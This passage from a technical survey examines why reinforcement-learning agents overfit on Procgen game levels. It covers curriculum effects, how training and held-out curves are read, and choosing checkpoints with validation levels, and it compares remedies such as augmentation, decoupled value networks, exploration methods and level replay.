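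Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. The levels vary in difficulty, so an agent can succeed on the easy ones early in training and use what it learns there on harder ones, even though nobody has ordered the levels. In the original CoinRun, the generator gives each level one of three difficulty grades with equal probability. The grade affects the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear.

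However, about a third of CoinRun levels have the lowest difficulty grade whether the training set contains 100 levels or 10,000, so the explanation also depends on agents learning differently from large sets. An agent trained on 100 levels can learn a separate solution to each, and a solution that works on only one easy level is little use on a hard one. According to Cobbe and colleagues, agents trained on more levels are more likely to learn skills that transfer between training levels, which raises their score on the whole set.

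The single-level exploration tests in the Procgen paper give some support to this account. PPO earned no reward in any of the eight games when it trained on one hand-picked hard level. If every episode returns zero, the agent can't learn which actions are better. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that training on a variety of levels can make exploration easier, and that an otherwise manageable game can become impossible to learn without that variety.

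These tests show that PPO needs some levels on which it can find a reward by chance, but they are weak evidence about why training scores rise. The researchers chose levels for their difficulty, so the training sets differed in difficulty as well as size. PPO might have had no trouble with a single easy level. A shortage of easy levels is also unlikely to be a problem in a set of 100, since the chance that 100 random CoinRun levels include none of the lowest difficulty grade is about two in a billion billion. To test the curriculum explanation, researchers could train agents on the same hard levels with and without easier ones, and compare their scores on the hard levels.

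Later work suggests that the mix and timing of levels matter. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) introduced a method that chooses training levels by how much the agent seems likely to learn from them. The method improved generalisation in 10 of the 16 Procgen games. The most useful levels changed during training, and where rewards were rare, the method produced a curriculum without one being specified.

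*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses mathematically how language models learn when trained by reinforcement learning on problems of mixed difficulty. When difficulty increases in small steps, progress on easier problems carries over to harder ones, but large jumps delay this. If game-playing agents learn in the same way, a larger set of training levels may also help by filling gaps in the range of difficulty.

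### Training on levels in a fixed order

An agent may train on far fewer levels than a game contains. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, the agents rarely got past the 20th level in any game, even in the easy setting. They therefore mostly trained on 20 levels or fewer, with the most practice on the earliest. Their return dropped sharply on random sequences, which is consistent with the other curves, where agents overfitted badly even with 100 training levels.

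The scoring somewhat exaggerates the drop. An episode continues until the agent fails, so small differences in skill add up over many levels. An agent that solves 95% of levels completes 19 on average before its first failure, while one that solves 60% completes only 1.5. The return would fall by more than 90% even though the success rate fell by just over a third. The experiment also does not separate the effect of the fixed order from that of having so few levels, because it had no comparison group trained on the same levels in random order.

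### Results from 2025 and 2026

The closest recent counterpart to the CoinRun experiment uses *Super Mario Bros.*, also a platform game. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained PPO agents on 100 to 50,000 generated levels and tested them on 1,000 held-out ones. All the agents earned rewards for making progress and finishing levels. "Runner" agents had no other rewards, while "killer" agents also earned them for defeating enemies and "collector" agents for picking up coins and power-ups. The table shows the percentage of held-out levels won.

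| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| 10,000 | 63.0 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| 50,000 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 85.5 |

Training on more levels helped every type of agent, up to 10,000 levels. Beyond that, the runner barely improved, the collector continued to gain and the killer got worse. Arimura and colleagues suggest that the killer had too little practice on each level, because all the agents trained for the same total number of steps. Fighting enemies is risky and may take more practice to learn than running or collecting. They did not test this explanation by training the agents for longer.

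The win rates are also higher than they would be in an ordinary Procgen test, because each agent had ten attempts at a level and a single success counted as a win. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of success on each attempt would win 65% of levels, about the same as the best runner. The figures are still useful for comparing training sets, but they do not measure how reliably an agent plays a new level.

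*DeliveryGym* (2026) varies the number of training tasks while keeping the amount of training fixed. Its agent plans deliveries in a simulated city and earns income over a shift. Increasing the pool of training tasks from 200 to 144,000 raised the agent's income in evaluation by 47%. The last step, from 3,200 tasks to 144,000, added 11%, even though the agent had only 2,400 training attempts with either pool and could not have tried most of the tasks in the larger one. Increasing the number of city maps from one to eight raised income by 61%, more than adding thousands of tasks on the same map did.

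The way an agent learns also affects how many levels it needs to generalise. *Latent learning* (2025) trained agents to navigate grid worlds. Agents that learned by reinforcement did much worse on the tests when the number of training maps fell from 3,072 to 100, but those that learned by copying an expert could generalise from 100 maps. The paper suggests that the different training objectives or input formats may be responsible, but does not establish the cause.

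*Witness* (2026), a study of interactive puzzle games, concludes that a variety of levels is unnecessary. Its agents trained on fixed levels, and their gains carried over to unseen layouts with the same rules. The gap between trained and unseen layouts did not grow during training. This is an exception to the Procgen pattern, but the model could already complete some of the puzzles before reinforcement learning began, whereas Procgen agents normally start with untrained networks. Prior skill may reduce the number of levels needed, though the experiment did not compare models with and without it.

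Researchers who train language models are now also studying how generalisation depends on the number of environments, meaning different games or task types. *RLVE* (2025) found that training on more environments consistently improved four language models' performance on 50 environments they had not trained on. A single environment could already generate unlimited problems, so the benefit came from new kinds of task. The paper compares this with the Procgen results, although Procgen agents train on more levels of one game and do not have to learn another.

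Adding new kinds of task can also reduce performance. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained image-and-text models on a growing share of 200 environments, with a fixed computing budget. Performance did not rise steadily and sometimes fell. In a separate comparison, one model trained on a mixture of environments scored 10.7% lower than models trained on each environment separately. When the researchers replaced the images with text descriptions of the same tasks, the loss was 1.3%, so most of the interference came from learning to read the images rather than from conflicts between the tasks.

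## How training and test curves show overfitting

Researchers plot the return on training levels and on held-out levels throughout training to see how the generalisation gap arose. The final gap alone does not show this, since two agents can have the same final gap even if one is still improving on new levels and the other stopped improving long ago.

### How researchers make the curves

The horizontal axis shows the agent's training time steps, and the vertical axis shows its mean return. At regular intervals during training, researchers measure the agent's return on the training and held-out levels, which adds one point to each curve. Play on held-out levels does not count towards the time steps. The curves start close together because an untrained network acts almost at random.

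The same algorithm gives different results when its network starts from different random weights, so researchers repeat each experiment. Cobbe and colleagues trained three agents per game for their standard hard curves, and Raileanu and Fergus trained ten per game in the easy setting. The line on the graph is the mean over these runs, and the shaded band usually extends one standard deviation above and below it.

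The band shows how much single runs differ. The standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, shows how precisely the experiment has measured the mean. In Leaper, Raileanu and Fergus's PPO agents averaged 5.5 on training levels and 4.9 on held-out levels, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 2.2. The standard deviation of the gap must then lie between 1.8 and 2.6, depending on how the two returns are correlated across runs. With ten runs, its standard error is between 0.57 and 0.82. The gap of 0.6 is at most about one standard error from zero, so it is weak evidence that these agents overfitted.

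Averaging can also hide what happens in single runs. If three agents each collapse briefly at different times, the mean curve shows three shallow dips, rather than the deep dip that occurred in each run. Smoothing the curves, as Justesen and colleagues did, flattens these dips further.

### PPO's results in all sixteen games

Raileanu and Fergus give PPO's final returns for every game after the standard easy run of 25 million steps on 200 levels. The table below adds the gap, both raw and normalised with Cobbe and colleagues' constants for easy mode. Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same test with the same PPO code and settings, also ten times per game. The last column shows their gaps.

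| Game | Training return | Held-out return | Gap | Normalised gap | Gap in Moon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 0.72 | 4.0 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 0.71 | 5.0 |
| Jumper | 8.3 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.34 | 3.0 |
| Miner | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 | 0.29 | 3.6 |
| Ninja | 7.3 | 5.9 | 1.4 | 0.22 | 2.1 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 0.21 | 3.6 |
| CaveFlyer | 6.7 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 0.19 | 1.9 |
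| CoinRun | 9.4 | 8.6 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 0.14 | 7.6 |
| Climber | 6.9 | 5.6 | 1.3 | 0.12 | 2.9 |
| Leaper | 5.5 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| FruitBot | 28.8 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 0.08 | 2.4 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 | 24.9 | 4.1 | 0.07 | 4.1 |
| BossFight | 8.0 | 7.4 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Chaser | 4.1 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Plunder | 6.1 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 1.2 |

The mean normalised score across the games is 0.52 on training levels and 0.31 on held-out levels. Maze and Heist account for about two fifths of this gap, so a method that helped only in those two games could noticeably shrink it. BigFish has the largest gap in raw return but the ninth largest after normalisation.

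Most of the gaps are similar in the two papers, but Climber's is more than twice as large in Moon and colleagues' results. Their agents scored about the same as the other paper's on held-out Climber levels (5.5 against 5.6) but much higher on training levels (8.4 against 6.9). In Chaser, their training and held-out returns were both more than 50% higher, but the gap was only slightly larger (0.9 against 0.6). A new method's gap is therefore hard to compare with a PPO gap copied from an earlier paper, even when the settings match.

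### Four patterns

Training and test curves rise together most clearly in BossFight. A random agent scores less than 0.1 on both training and held-out levels, according to Keshari, while the trained agents reach 8.0 on training levels and 7.4 on held-out levels. About nine tenths of the improvement carried over to new levels, so the agents must have learned skills that apply across BossFight levels. They still have much to learn, because 7.4 is only a little over halfway up the normalised scale.

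Training and test returns can also move apart while both are rising. In Keshari's StarPilot experiments, a gap opened between 8 and 25 million steps while the return on held-out levels rose by half. In such cases, the agent is overfitting while still improving on new levels. Stopping training early would reduce the gap but produce an agent that performs worse on those levels.

**The training curve rises while the held-out curve flattens.** In Maze, agents end up scoring 9.1 on training levels, close to the maximum of 10, but only 5.5 on held-out levels, where an agent that cannot see the maze would score about 5. In Heist, Keshari reads Cobbe and colleagues' published held-out curve for the easy difficulty as ending near 2, below the 3.5 a blind agent would score. Nearly everything these agents gained from training applies only to the levels they trained on.

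A flat held-out curve is evidence of overfitting only if the training curve keeps rising. If both are flat, the agent has stopped learning. The held-out curve also flattens when an agent approaches the maximum return, which is a success. CoinRun's return of 8.6 out of 10 leaves fairly little room for improvement, whereas Maze's 5.5 leaves plenty.

One sign of overfitting is a score on held-out levels that peaks and then falls. After the peak, further training makes the agent worse at new levels, so an earlier version would have been the better choice. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a similar pattern for PPO on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, although its test added noise to the simulation instead of using new levels. Training and test scores improved together at first, and then the agent began to overfit.

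*An Empirical Study on Hyperparameters and their Interdependence for RL Generalization* (2019) found that, with 500 CoinRun training levels, some test curves dropped suddenly while the training curves stayed stable. The runs with these drops also ended with lower test scores. In other cases both curves dropped together, which the paper attributes to an update that changed the network too much. A joint drop is a sign of unstable training and gives little evidence about overfitting.

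Keshari's FruitBot results can't show whether agents got worse with more training, because they come from separate runs rather than repeated measurements of the same runs. The held-out return was 22.9 after 8 million steps and 21.0 after 25 million, while the training return rose from 24.1 to 26.9. The shorter runs used 16 parallel copies of the game and the longer ones used 256, so the change in settings may have caused the fall in held-out return.

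**Both curves stay low.** A small gap can mean that an agent learned little in training. Plunder has the smallest normalised gap in the table, but PPO barely learned to play it. It scored 6.1 on training levels and 5.2 on unseen ones, in a game where a blind agent gets 4.5 and the maximum is 30. Phasic policy gradient, the algorithm behind the winning entry in the 2020 competition, scored 16.4 and 14.3 in the same experiments. Its gap of 2.1 is more than twice PPO's, but it plays unseen levels far better.

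BossFight and Plunder have almost the same normalised gap between their training and test curves, but PPO learned to generalise in BossFight and hardly learned Plunder at all. Only the height of the curves shows this difference.

### Comparing easy and hard curves

Cobbe and colleagues published baseline curves for the easy and hard settings. The hard curves, from agents trained on 500 levels, show substantial overfitting in most games. Points at the same number of steps on the easy and hard curves represent different amounts of training, so they shouldn't be compared directly.

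| | Easy baseline | Hard baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 200 | 500 |
| Length of the run | 25 million steps | 200 million steps |
| Copies of the game played at once | 64 | 256 |
| Steps collected per training cycle | 16,384 | 65,536 |
| Training cycles after 25 million steps | 1,526 | 381 |
| Training cycles in the whole run | 1,526 | 3,052 |
| Steps per level after 25 million steps | 125,000 | 50,000 |

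An easy run ends after 25 million steps, or 125,000 steps per level. At the same step count, a hard run has made a quarter as many network updates and given the agent less than half as much practice on each level. It reaches 125,000 steps per level only after 62.5 million steps. A small gap between training and test scores early in a hard run may therefore mean only that the agent has not had time to overfit.

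Gaps measured in the same setting can also differ widely. After 8 million steps on easy Dodgeball, Keshari's agents scored 1.7 on training levels and 1.1 on held-out levels, a gap of 0.6. After 25 million steps, Raileanu and Fergus's agents scored 5.3 and 1.6, a gap of 3.7. From Keshari's result alone, a reader might conclude that PPO hardly overfits in this game. Keshari also used fewer copies of the game and did not rescale the rewards, so the extra training may not explain the whole difference.

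The generalisation gap also varies between studies that train for the same number of steps. At 25 million steps on easy FruitBot, the gap was 2.6 in Raileanu and Fergus's runs, 2.4 in Moon and colleagues' and 5.9 in Keshari's. Keshari's agents had completed only 381 training cycles, a quarter of the usual number, but had the widest gap.

Differences in learning speed make it harder to compare algorithms. Moon and colleagues developed a variant of phasic policy gradient that updates the value network less often but with more data. On held-out Dodgeball levels, it needed about 2.5 million steps to match what phasic policy gradient reached after 25 million. If researchers compare a fast and a slow learner after the same number of steps, the slow one may have a smaller gap between training and held-out return because it has learned less. Plotting held-out return against training return avoids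 this, because it shows how well each agent plays held-out levels when both have the same training return. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* plots its methods this way.

### Running averages mix several agents

Many published curves plot a running average of recent episodes, so each point can cover several versions of the agent. The number of versions depends on how long episodes last. In an easy run, 64 copies of the game each advance 256 steps per cycle. If episodes last about 100 steps, as they did in OpenAI's first CoinRun experiments, the copies finish about 160 episodes per cycle, and an average over the last 100 describes a recent agent fairly well. If episodes last 1,000 steps, the copies finish only about 16 per cycle, so the same average covers about six cycles. Each of these longer episodes also spans about four successive versions of the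 agent.

The average therefore lags behind the agent's current performance. It is too low while the agent is improving, and it makes a sudden drop, like those in the CoinRun test curves, look later and more gradual. Using the same kind of average for both sets of levels does not remove the problem. If the training return is rising quickly and the held-out return is flat, the lag lowers only the training figure, so the gap looks smaller than it is.

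Testing a checkpoint, a saved copy of the network's weights, avoids the lag at the cost of extra computing time.

### Choosing a checkpoint requires validation levels

If the held-out curve peaks and then falls, the best checkpoint comes before the last one. Training return is a poor guide to which checkpoint to keep, since it may keep rising after held-out return has begun to fall. If researchers keep the checkpoint with the highest held-out return and report that return as the result, it is not an independent measure of how well the agent plays new levels, because the same levels were used to choose the checkpoint.

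The reported score will also tend to be too high if it is the best of several test results. Suppose a researcher saves 20 checkpoints of a CoinRun agent, each of which would solve 60% of the game's levels, and tests each one on 100 levels. Each result would have a standard error of about five percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 results would be about 69% on average. In practice, neighbouring checkpoints solve many of the same levels, which reduces the bias but does not remove it.

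A third set of levels solves this problem. The agent learns on the training levels, the researcher chooses a checkpoint by its return on the validation levels, and only that checkpoint plays the test levels. This is easy in Procgen because the generator can supply as many levels as needed. A researcher could train on seeds 0 to 199, validate on seeds 1,000 to 1,499 and test on seeds 10,000 to 14,999. The training return used to calculate the generalisation gap should also come from the chosen checkpoint, because subtracting the best held-out return from the final training return would compare two different agents.

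Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the method of choosing matters. They trained PPO on seven simulated control tasks, 30 times each, and estimated the true return of every version of the agent from 500 starting positions. They then compared three ways of choosing a version:

- taking the last one
- taking the one with the best average over recent training episodes
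- taking the one that did best in separate validation episodes

Choosing an agent by validation gave a better agent in about 66% of comparisons than either taking the last version or choosing by the average over training episodes. Validation helped most when the agent's return had fallen far below its earlier best. When the return had declined little, the last version was often good enough. Choosing by the training average was not much better than taking the last version. The validation episodes used about a fifth as much computation as training. They came from the task the agent had trained on, so the experiment shows the value of fresh episodes but did not test generalisation to new levels.

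In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained agents to control simulated robots in one environment with standard physics. They used 25 other environments with altered physical properties, such as mass, friction or gravity, for validation, and 100 more for testing.

Their method searches for a reward function that trains agents to cope with unfamiliar physics. In each round, an evolutionary algorithm proposes 60 reward functions, and PPO trains an agent with each one in the standard environment. The agents then play in the validation environments, where only their total score under the original reward is recorded. These scores guide the next set of reward functions, and the next round starts from the best agent. The search runs for up to 100 rounds.

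| Task | PPO: test return | Evolved rewards: test return |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 527 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,566 |

The returns are averages over five trials. A full search scores 6,000 agents on the same 25 validation environments, so the winner's validation score probably overestimates its performance. The search did not use the test environments, so the returns in the table are a fair measure of the final agents.

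However, they do not show that the evolved rewards caused the improvement. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best of many agents may account for some of it, and propose running the same search with the original reward throughout to test this. The search also used far more training than the PPO baseline, which had 30 million steps. A full search adds about 490 million, although the baseline had stopped improving by the end of its run.

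Researchers also need validation levels when they tune an algorithm's settings. Moon and colleagues could reproduce the published results of one of Raileanu and Fergus's methods only by using different settings for different games. With one set of settings for all 16 games, the method's held-out return in Plunder was 5.6, compared with the published 20.7. If researchers choose each game's settings by test return, the final score is biased in the same way as when they choose a checkpoint by test return.

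## What overfitted agents learn, and which remedies work

Training and test curves show that an agent has overfitted, but not what it has learned. Researchers have proposed four main explanations. Agents may rely on irrelevant details in the image, use features that identify particular levels, or act too confidently on levels they do not know. They may also spend much of their training on levels from which they can learn little more. Each explanation has led to remedies that researchers have tested on Procgen.

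### Irrelevant details in the image

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) found that agents trained on *Sonic the Hedgehog* relied on the timer at the top of the screen. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard, as well as background clouds and textures. Because the game is deterministic, the timer is a good guide to how far the agent has got through a familiar level. Agents that could see only the scoreboard still reached the same target training return, 5,000, as agents that saw the whole screen.

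The researchers then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. The average return on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with the Nature-CNN encoder and from 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA-CNN. The standard deviation between runs was 40. The gain was only about a tenth, so the scoreboard probably caused just part of the overfitting.

Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting. They describe what the agent sees as

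$$o = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big)$$

where $s$ is the true state of the game and $\theta$ identifies the level. The features in $f(s)$ mean the same thing on every level, such as the positions of the character and the enemies. The features in $g_\theta(s)$, such as the scenery, change from level to level, and $h$ combines both kinds into one image. On a single level, an agent can often work out the right action from either kind of feature, so a perfect training return does not show which kind it used. In a simple control problem where levels differed only in how they presented the state, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific features. Four times as many would about double it.

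Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same weakness in Procgen. They replaced the background in images from training levels with one from another Procgen game and left everything else in place. The right action did not change, but PPO agents changed their action probabilities by an average of 0.25 on a scale where 0 means no change.

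One remedy is image augmentation, which trains the agent on altered copies of the images it sees. One study used eight alterations, including random crops, greyscale, rotation and random colour changes. An alteration helps only if it leaves the correct action unchanged. Flipping the image horizontally swaps left and right, so the correct action can change.

Augmentation can also interfere with PPO's update, which divides an action's new probability by its old one. Suppose a network gives an action a probability of 0.30 on the original image and 0.10 on a greyscale copy. The ratio is 0.33, far below PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, even though the policy has not changed. In Chaser, Miner and StarPilot, agents trained this way with greyscale or randomly filtered images did much worse than ordinary PPO agents.

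Raileanu and colleagues avoid this by running PPO on the original images and using the altered ones only in two penalties:

$$J = J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha\,\Big( \text{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)\big] + \big(V(s) - V(\tilde s)\big)^2 \Big)$$

Here $\tilde s$ is the altered image and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalties. One penalty grows when the action probabilities differ between the two images, and the other when the predicted returns differ.

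The best alteration varies by game. Colour changes worked best in Ninja, Climber and Miner, a random filter in Jumper, and cropping in half of the 16 games. The full method, UCB-DrAC, therefore chooses an alteration before each update. It favours alterations that were followed by high training returns in recent updates, and those it has rarely tried. It does not use the held-out levels to choose.

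UCB-DrAC raised the average return by 19% on training levels and 40% on held-out levels, relative to PPO. In the median game, the gains were 2% and 18%, so a few games account for much of the average gain. Choosing alterations at random raised the held-out average by 3%, while using random crops in every game raised it by 33%. UCB-DrAC also reduced the agents' response to a changed background from 0.25 to 0.16, so some sensitivity to scenery remained.

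### Predicting value by recognising the level

Irrelevant scenery can also help an agent predict its return, as in the pair of similar-looking Ninja levels that Raileanu and Fergus compared. Ninja's only reward is 10, for reaching the goal.

| | Shorter level | Longer level |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Black | Blue |
| Objects in the opening frame | Same arrangement | Same arrangement |
| Best first action | Move right | Move right |
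| Steps a PPO agent takes to finish | 24 | 50 |
| Value of the opening frame | 9.76 | 9.51 |

The values assume a discount factor of 0.999, a common choice, so a reward loses 0.1% of its value for every step the agent waits. The policy needs only the positions of the objects, but the value network has to output different numbers for the two frames, which differ only in scenery. Because the two networks usually share an encoder in PPO, the policy ends up using features that identify training levels.

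Raileanu and Fergus plotted the predicted value throughout an episode of Ninja. For an agent trained on 200 levels, the prediction rose almost linearly as the agent approached the goal. The network had evidently learned how many steps remained, which single frames do not show. The prediction did not rise this way for an agent trained on 10,000 levels, which generalised better.

Raileanu and Fergus note that agents trained with completely separate policy and value networks make no progress in many Procgen games. The policy's own training signal is sparse and noisy, and the encoder learns many of its useful features from predicting value. Their method, decoupled advantage actor-critic (DAAC), separates the two networks but also trains the policy network to predict the advantage instead of the value. Moving right in the opening frame is about equally helpful in both Ninja levels, so the advantage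 depends much less on the level's length than the value does.

In tests on four games, DAAC did better than a version that predicted value instead of advantage, and better than a version of PPO that predicted both with a single network. Predicting advantage and using separate networks therefore both seem to matter.

An extended version, IDAAC, adds a network that takes the encoder's output for two frames and predicts which came first in the episode. The encoder is trained to make that prediction as uncertain as possible, which should remove information about how far through the level the agent is. On average, DAAC raised PPO's held-out return by 62% and IDAAC by 64%. With ten runs each, the standard error of this two-point difference is almost three percentage points, so the results don't show that the extra network helps on Procgen as a whole.

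Moon and colleagues looked at how well the value network learns from one frame to the next. They measured its "stiffness", which is the cosine of the angle between the updates that two frames call for:

$$\rho(s,s') = \frac{\nabla J_V(s)\cdot\nabla J_V(s')}{\|\nabla J_V(s)\|\,\|\nabla J_V(s')\|}$$

When the stiffness between two frames is close to 1, improving the network's prediction for one also improves it for the other, whereas close to 0 the network has to learn each frame almost separately. In four games, stiffness fell as the number of training levels rose towards 200, which Moon and colleagues interpret as a greater tendency to memorise.

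This seems to conflict with Raileanu and Fergus, who found the clearest signs of memorisation in agents trained on few levels. But one study measured how accurate the predictions are, and the other measured how much an update carries over between frames. Both found that predicting value becomes harder as levels are added.

Moon and colleagues first tried to keep value predictions low, either by reducing the discount factor from 0.999 to 0.995 or by penalising large predictions. Both methods improved average training and test returns, but in BigFish the predictions later stopped rising while the true values kept growing. Their delayed critic (a critic is a value network) avoids this by alternating between two phases. In the more frequent phase, the policy learns from fresh play while a penalty discourages changes to the value predictions. In the other, the value network learns from all the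 play collected since its last update while a penalty discourages changes to the policy. The value predictions lag behind the true values early in training and catch up later.

The delayed critic raised the average held-out return to 85% above PPO's. A second version, which also learns to tell real game transitions from ones with the wrong action or next frame, reached 102% above PPO. Both use a single encoder for policy and value, as PPO does, so a shared encoder is not harmful in itself. How the value network is trained seems to matter more.

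### Acting confidently on unfamiliar levels

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that better image features may not be enough for an agent to generalise. It gives the example of a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. The robot can look through every window, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map, which always works if the robot reads it correctly. With enough practice, it can learn to read the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. If it misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows would work better in a new zoo, but nothing in its training rewards choosing the windows over the map.

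Another test of the idea used a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses what it is until it answers correctly, losing a point for each wrong guess. An agent trained with deep Q-learning always made the same guess for a given picture. This worked on training pictures, where the guess was right, but when the agent guessed wrong on a new picture, it repeated that guess for the rest of the episode.

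Suppose the agent should be 90% sure that a new picture shows a shirt, with a 10% chance that it is a coat. If it always guesses "shirt", it never finishes the 10% of episodes in which the picture shows a coat. If it can remember its guesses, it should try "shirt" and then "coat", making 0.1 wrong guesses on average. Ghosh and colleagues show that an agent without memory should guess each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being correct, here 75% for "shirt" and 25% for "coat". It then makes 0.6 wrong guesses on average, compared with 1.0 if it guesses "shirt" 90% of the time.

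Their general argument treats an unseen level as a situation with hidden information. Let $D$ be what the agent has experienced in training, and let $M$ be a version of the game that is consistent with it. The expected test return of a policy is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M|D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big].$$

The agent does not know which $M$ it is playing, even if the screen shows the whole level. The policy that maximises this average may have to explore, react to its own failures or choose actions that are not the best in any single $M$. Ordinary training optimises the policy for the training levels and does not encourage any of this behaviour.

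In Maze with only 50 training levels, PPO's return on held-out levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from. This may be because a policy that strongly favours one action can keep walking into the same wall at a dead end, where a random policy would eventually try something else. The result alone does not rule out other causes.

LEEP, a remedy from Ghosh and colleagues, trains four policies on overlapping subsets of the training levels and penalises them for diverging from a combined policy. The combined policy gives weight to any action that has a high probability under at least one of the four. LEEP beat PPO on held-out levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball.

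#### Exploring at test time

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, tested whether removing visual detail is enough to prevent memorisation. They hid the walls and the cheese in Maze and trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes. The agent could still identify each maze by which of its moves succeeded, and it solved 85% of the training mazes. On new mazes, it did about as well as a random agent.

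They then trained agents to explore instead of collecting the game's reward. These agents earned a reward for reaching states that looked different from those they had already seen in the episode. With 200 training levels, this behaviour transferred much better than behaviour learned from the game's own reward:

| Game | Gap when trained to explore | Gap when trained on the game's reward |
|---|---|---|
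| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

The two columns show different returns, since each agent is tested on the reward it trained for. The exploring agents also had memory, which Zisselman and colleagues left out of the other agents because it made those agents generalise worse.

ExpGen combines reward-seeking agents with a policy trained to explore. Several reward-seeking agents vote on each action. When they agree, ExpGen takes that action, and when they disagree, it follows the exploration policy until they agree again. ExpGen solved 83% of new levels in Maze and 74% in Heist, compared with about 55% and 25% for PPO. The best previous result in Maze was 66%, from LEEP.

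Procgen gives the full reward for reaching the cheese before time runs out, however long the route. An agent can therefore score well by searching systematically, so these scores do not show that the agents learned to work out a route from the maze's layout. An agent that searches effectively does play new levels better, but the improvement might be smaller on a test that rewarded short routes.

#### Exploring during training

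Exploration during training can also improve generalisation. In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) trained agents on a 5-by-5 grid, always starting from the same corner, and tested them from another. The agents stored a separate value for every square and action, so poor image features could not explain their mistakes. Agents that explored by taking occasional random actions learned the training route but often failed from the new corner, while agents that favoured rarely tried actions reliably found the best route from both.

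The team's method for Procgen, EDE, applies this to deep Q-learning. The network has several output heads, each predicting the range of possible returns for every action. If the heads agree that the return could be high or low, the agent may simply be unable to tell which level it is on, and trying the action again won't help. If the heads disagree with one another, the agent lacks experience. EDE chooses the action with the highest value of

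$$Q(s,a) + \varphi\,\sigma_{\text{epi}}(s,a)$$

where $Q$ is the predicted return, $\sigma_{\text{epi}}$ is the disagreement between the heads and $\varphi$ sets how much the agent explores. Each copy of the game uses a different $\varphi$, which makes the experience more varied.

On the standard easy test, EDE's interquartile mean score was more than twice that of the previous best Q-learning method, and its mean score was similar to IDAAC's. Its score on unseen levels was significantly lower when it explored according to both kinds of uncertainty. Exploration therefore seems to help most when it leads agents to experience they lack, rather than just making their behaviour more random.

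### Levels that teach unequal amounts

The standard procedure draws training levels with equal probability, so an agent may keep practising levels it has mastered. Prioritised level replay instead scores each level by the value network's recent errors there, and the agent replays high-scoring levels more often. The choice of level also depends on how long ago the agent last played it, since an old score may be out of date. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) compares several ways of scoring levels on two Procgen games. Only two scoring methods, both based on the size of the value network's errors, gave consistent improvements.

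Level replay raised PPO's average held-out return by 28% but its training return by 7%. The difference may be related to value overfitting. Once the value network has memorised a level, its errors there are small, so the agent plays that level less often. Level replay could therefore reduce memorisation as well as wasted practice, but these results do not separate the two effects.

Level replay also works well with augmentation. *Prioritized Level Replay* reports a return on held-out levels more than 76% above standard baselines when the two are combined. This is close to the 79% that gains of 28% and 40% would produce if they multiplied, so the two methods seem to address largely separate problems.

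### Regularisation tests in CoinRun

Other combinations of remedies have been less successful. Cobbe and colleagues tested general-purpose remedies, mostly borrowed from supervised learning, on CoinRun. They trained agents with the IMPALA-CNN encoder on 500 levels. In this setup, agents trained without the remedies solved 99% of training levels and 80% of new ones.

| Remedy | What it does | Training steps | Effect on new levels |
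|---|---|---|---|
| L2 regularisation | Penalises large network weights | 256 million | Clear improvement, best at a penalty of 0.0001 |
| Dropout | Switches off random parts of the network | 512 million | Smaller improvement than L2, best at 10% |
| Cutout | Covers random rectangles in the image with random colours | Not listed separately | Clear improvement |
| Batch normalisation | Rescales the signals inside the network | Not listed separately | Clear improvement |
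| Random actions | Sometimes replaces the agent's action with a random one | 512 million | Among the largest improvements |
| Larger entropy bonus | Rewards the policy for being less certain | 512 million | Similar to random actions |

Adding randomness helped more than any of the other remedies. Agents learned more slowly with it, so Cobbe and colleagues trained them for twice as long, and the extra steps may explain some of the advantage over L2. They also trained the dropout agents for twice as long, but dropout helped less, so training time is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

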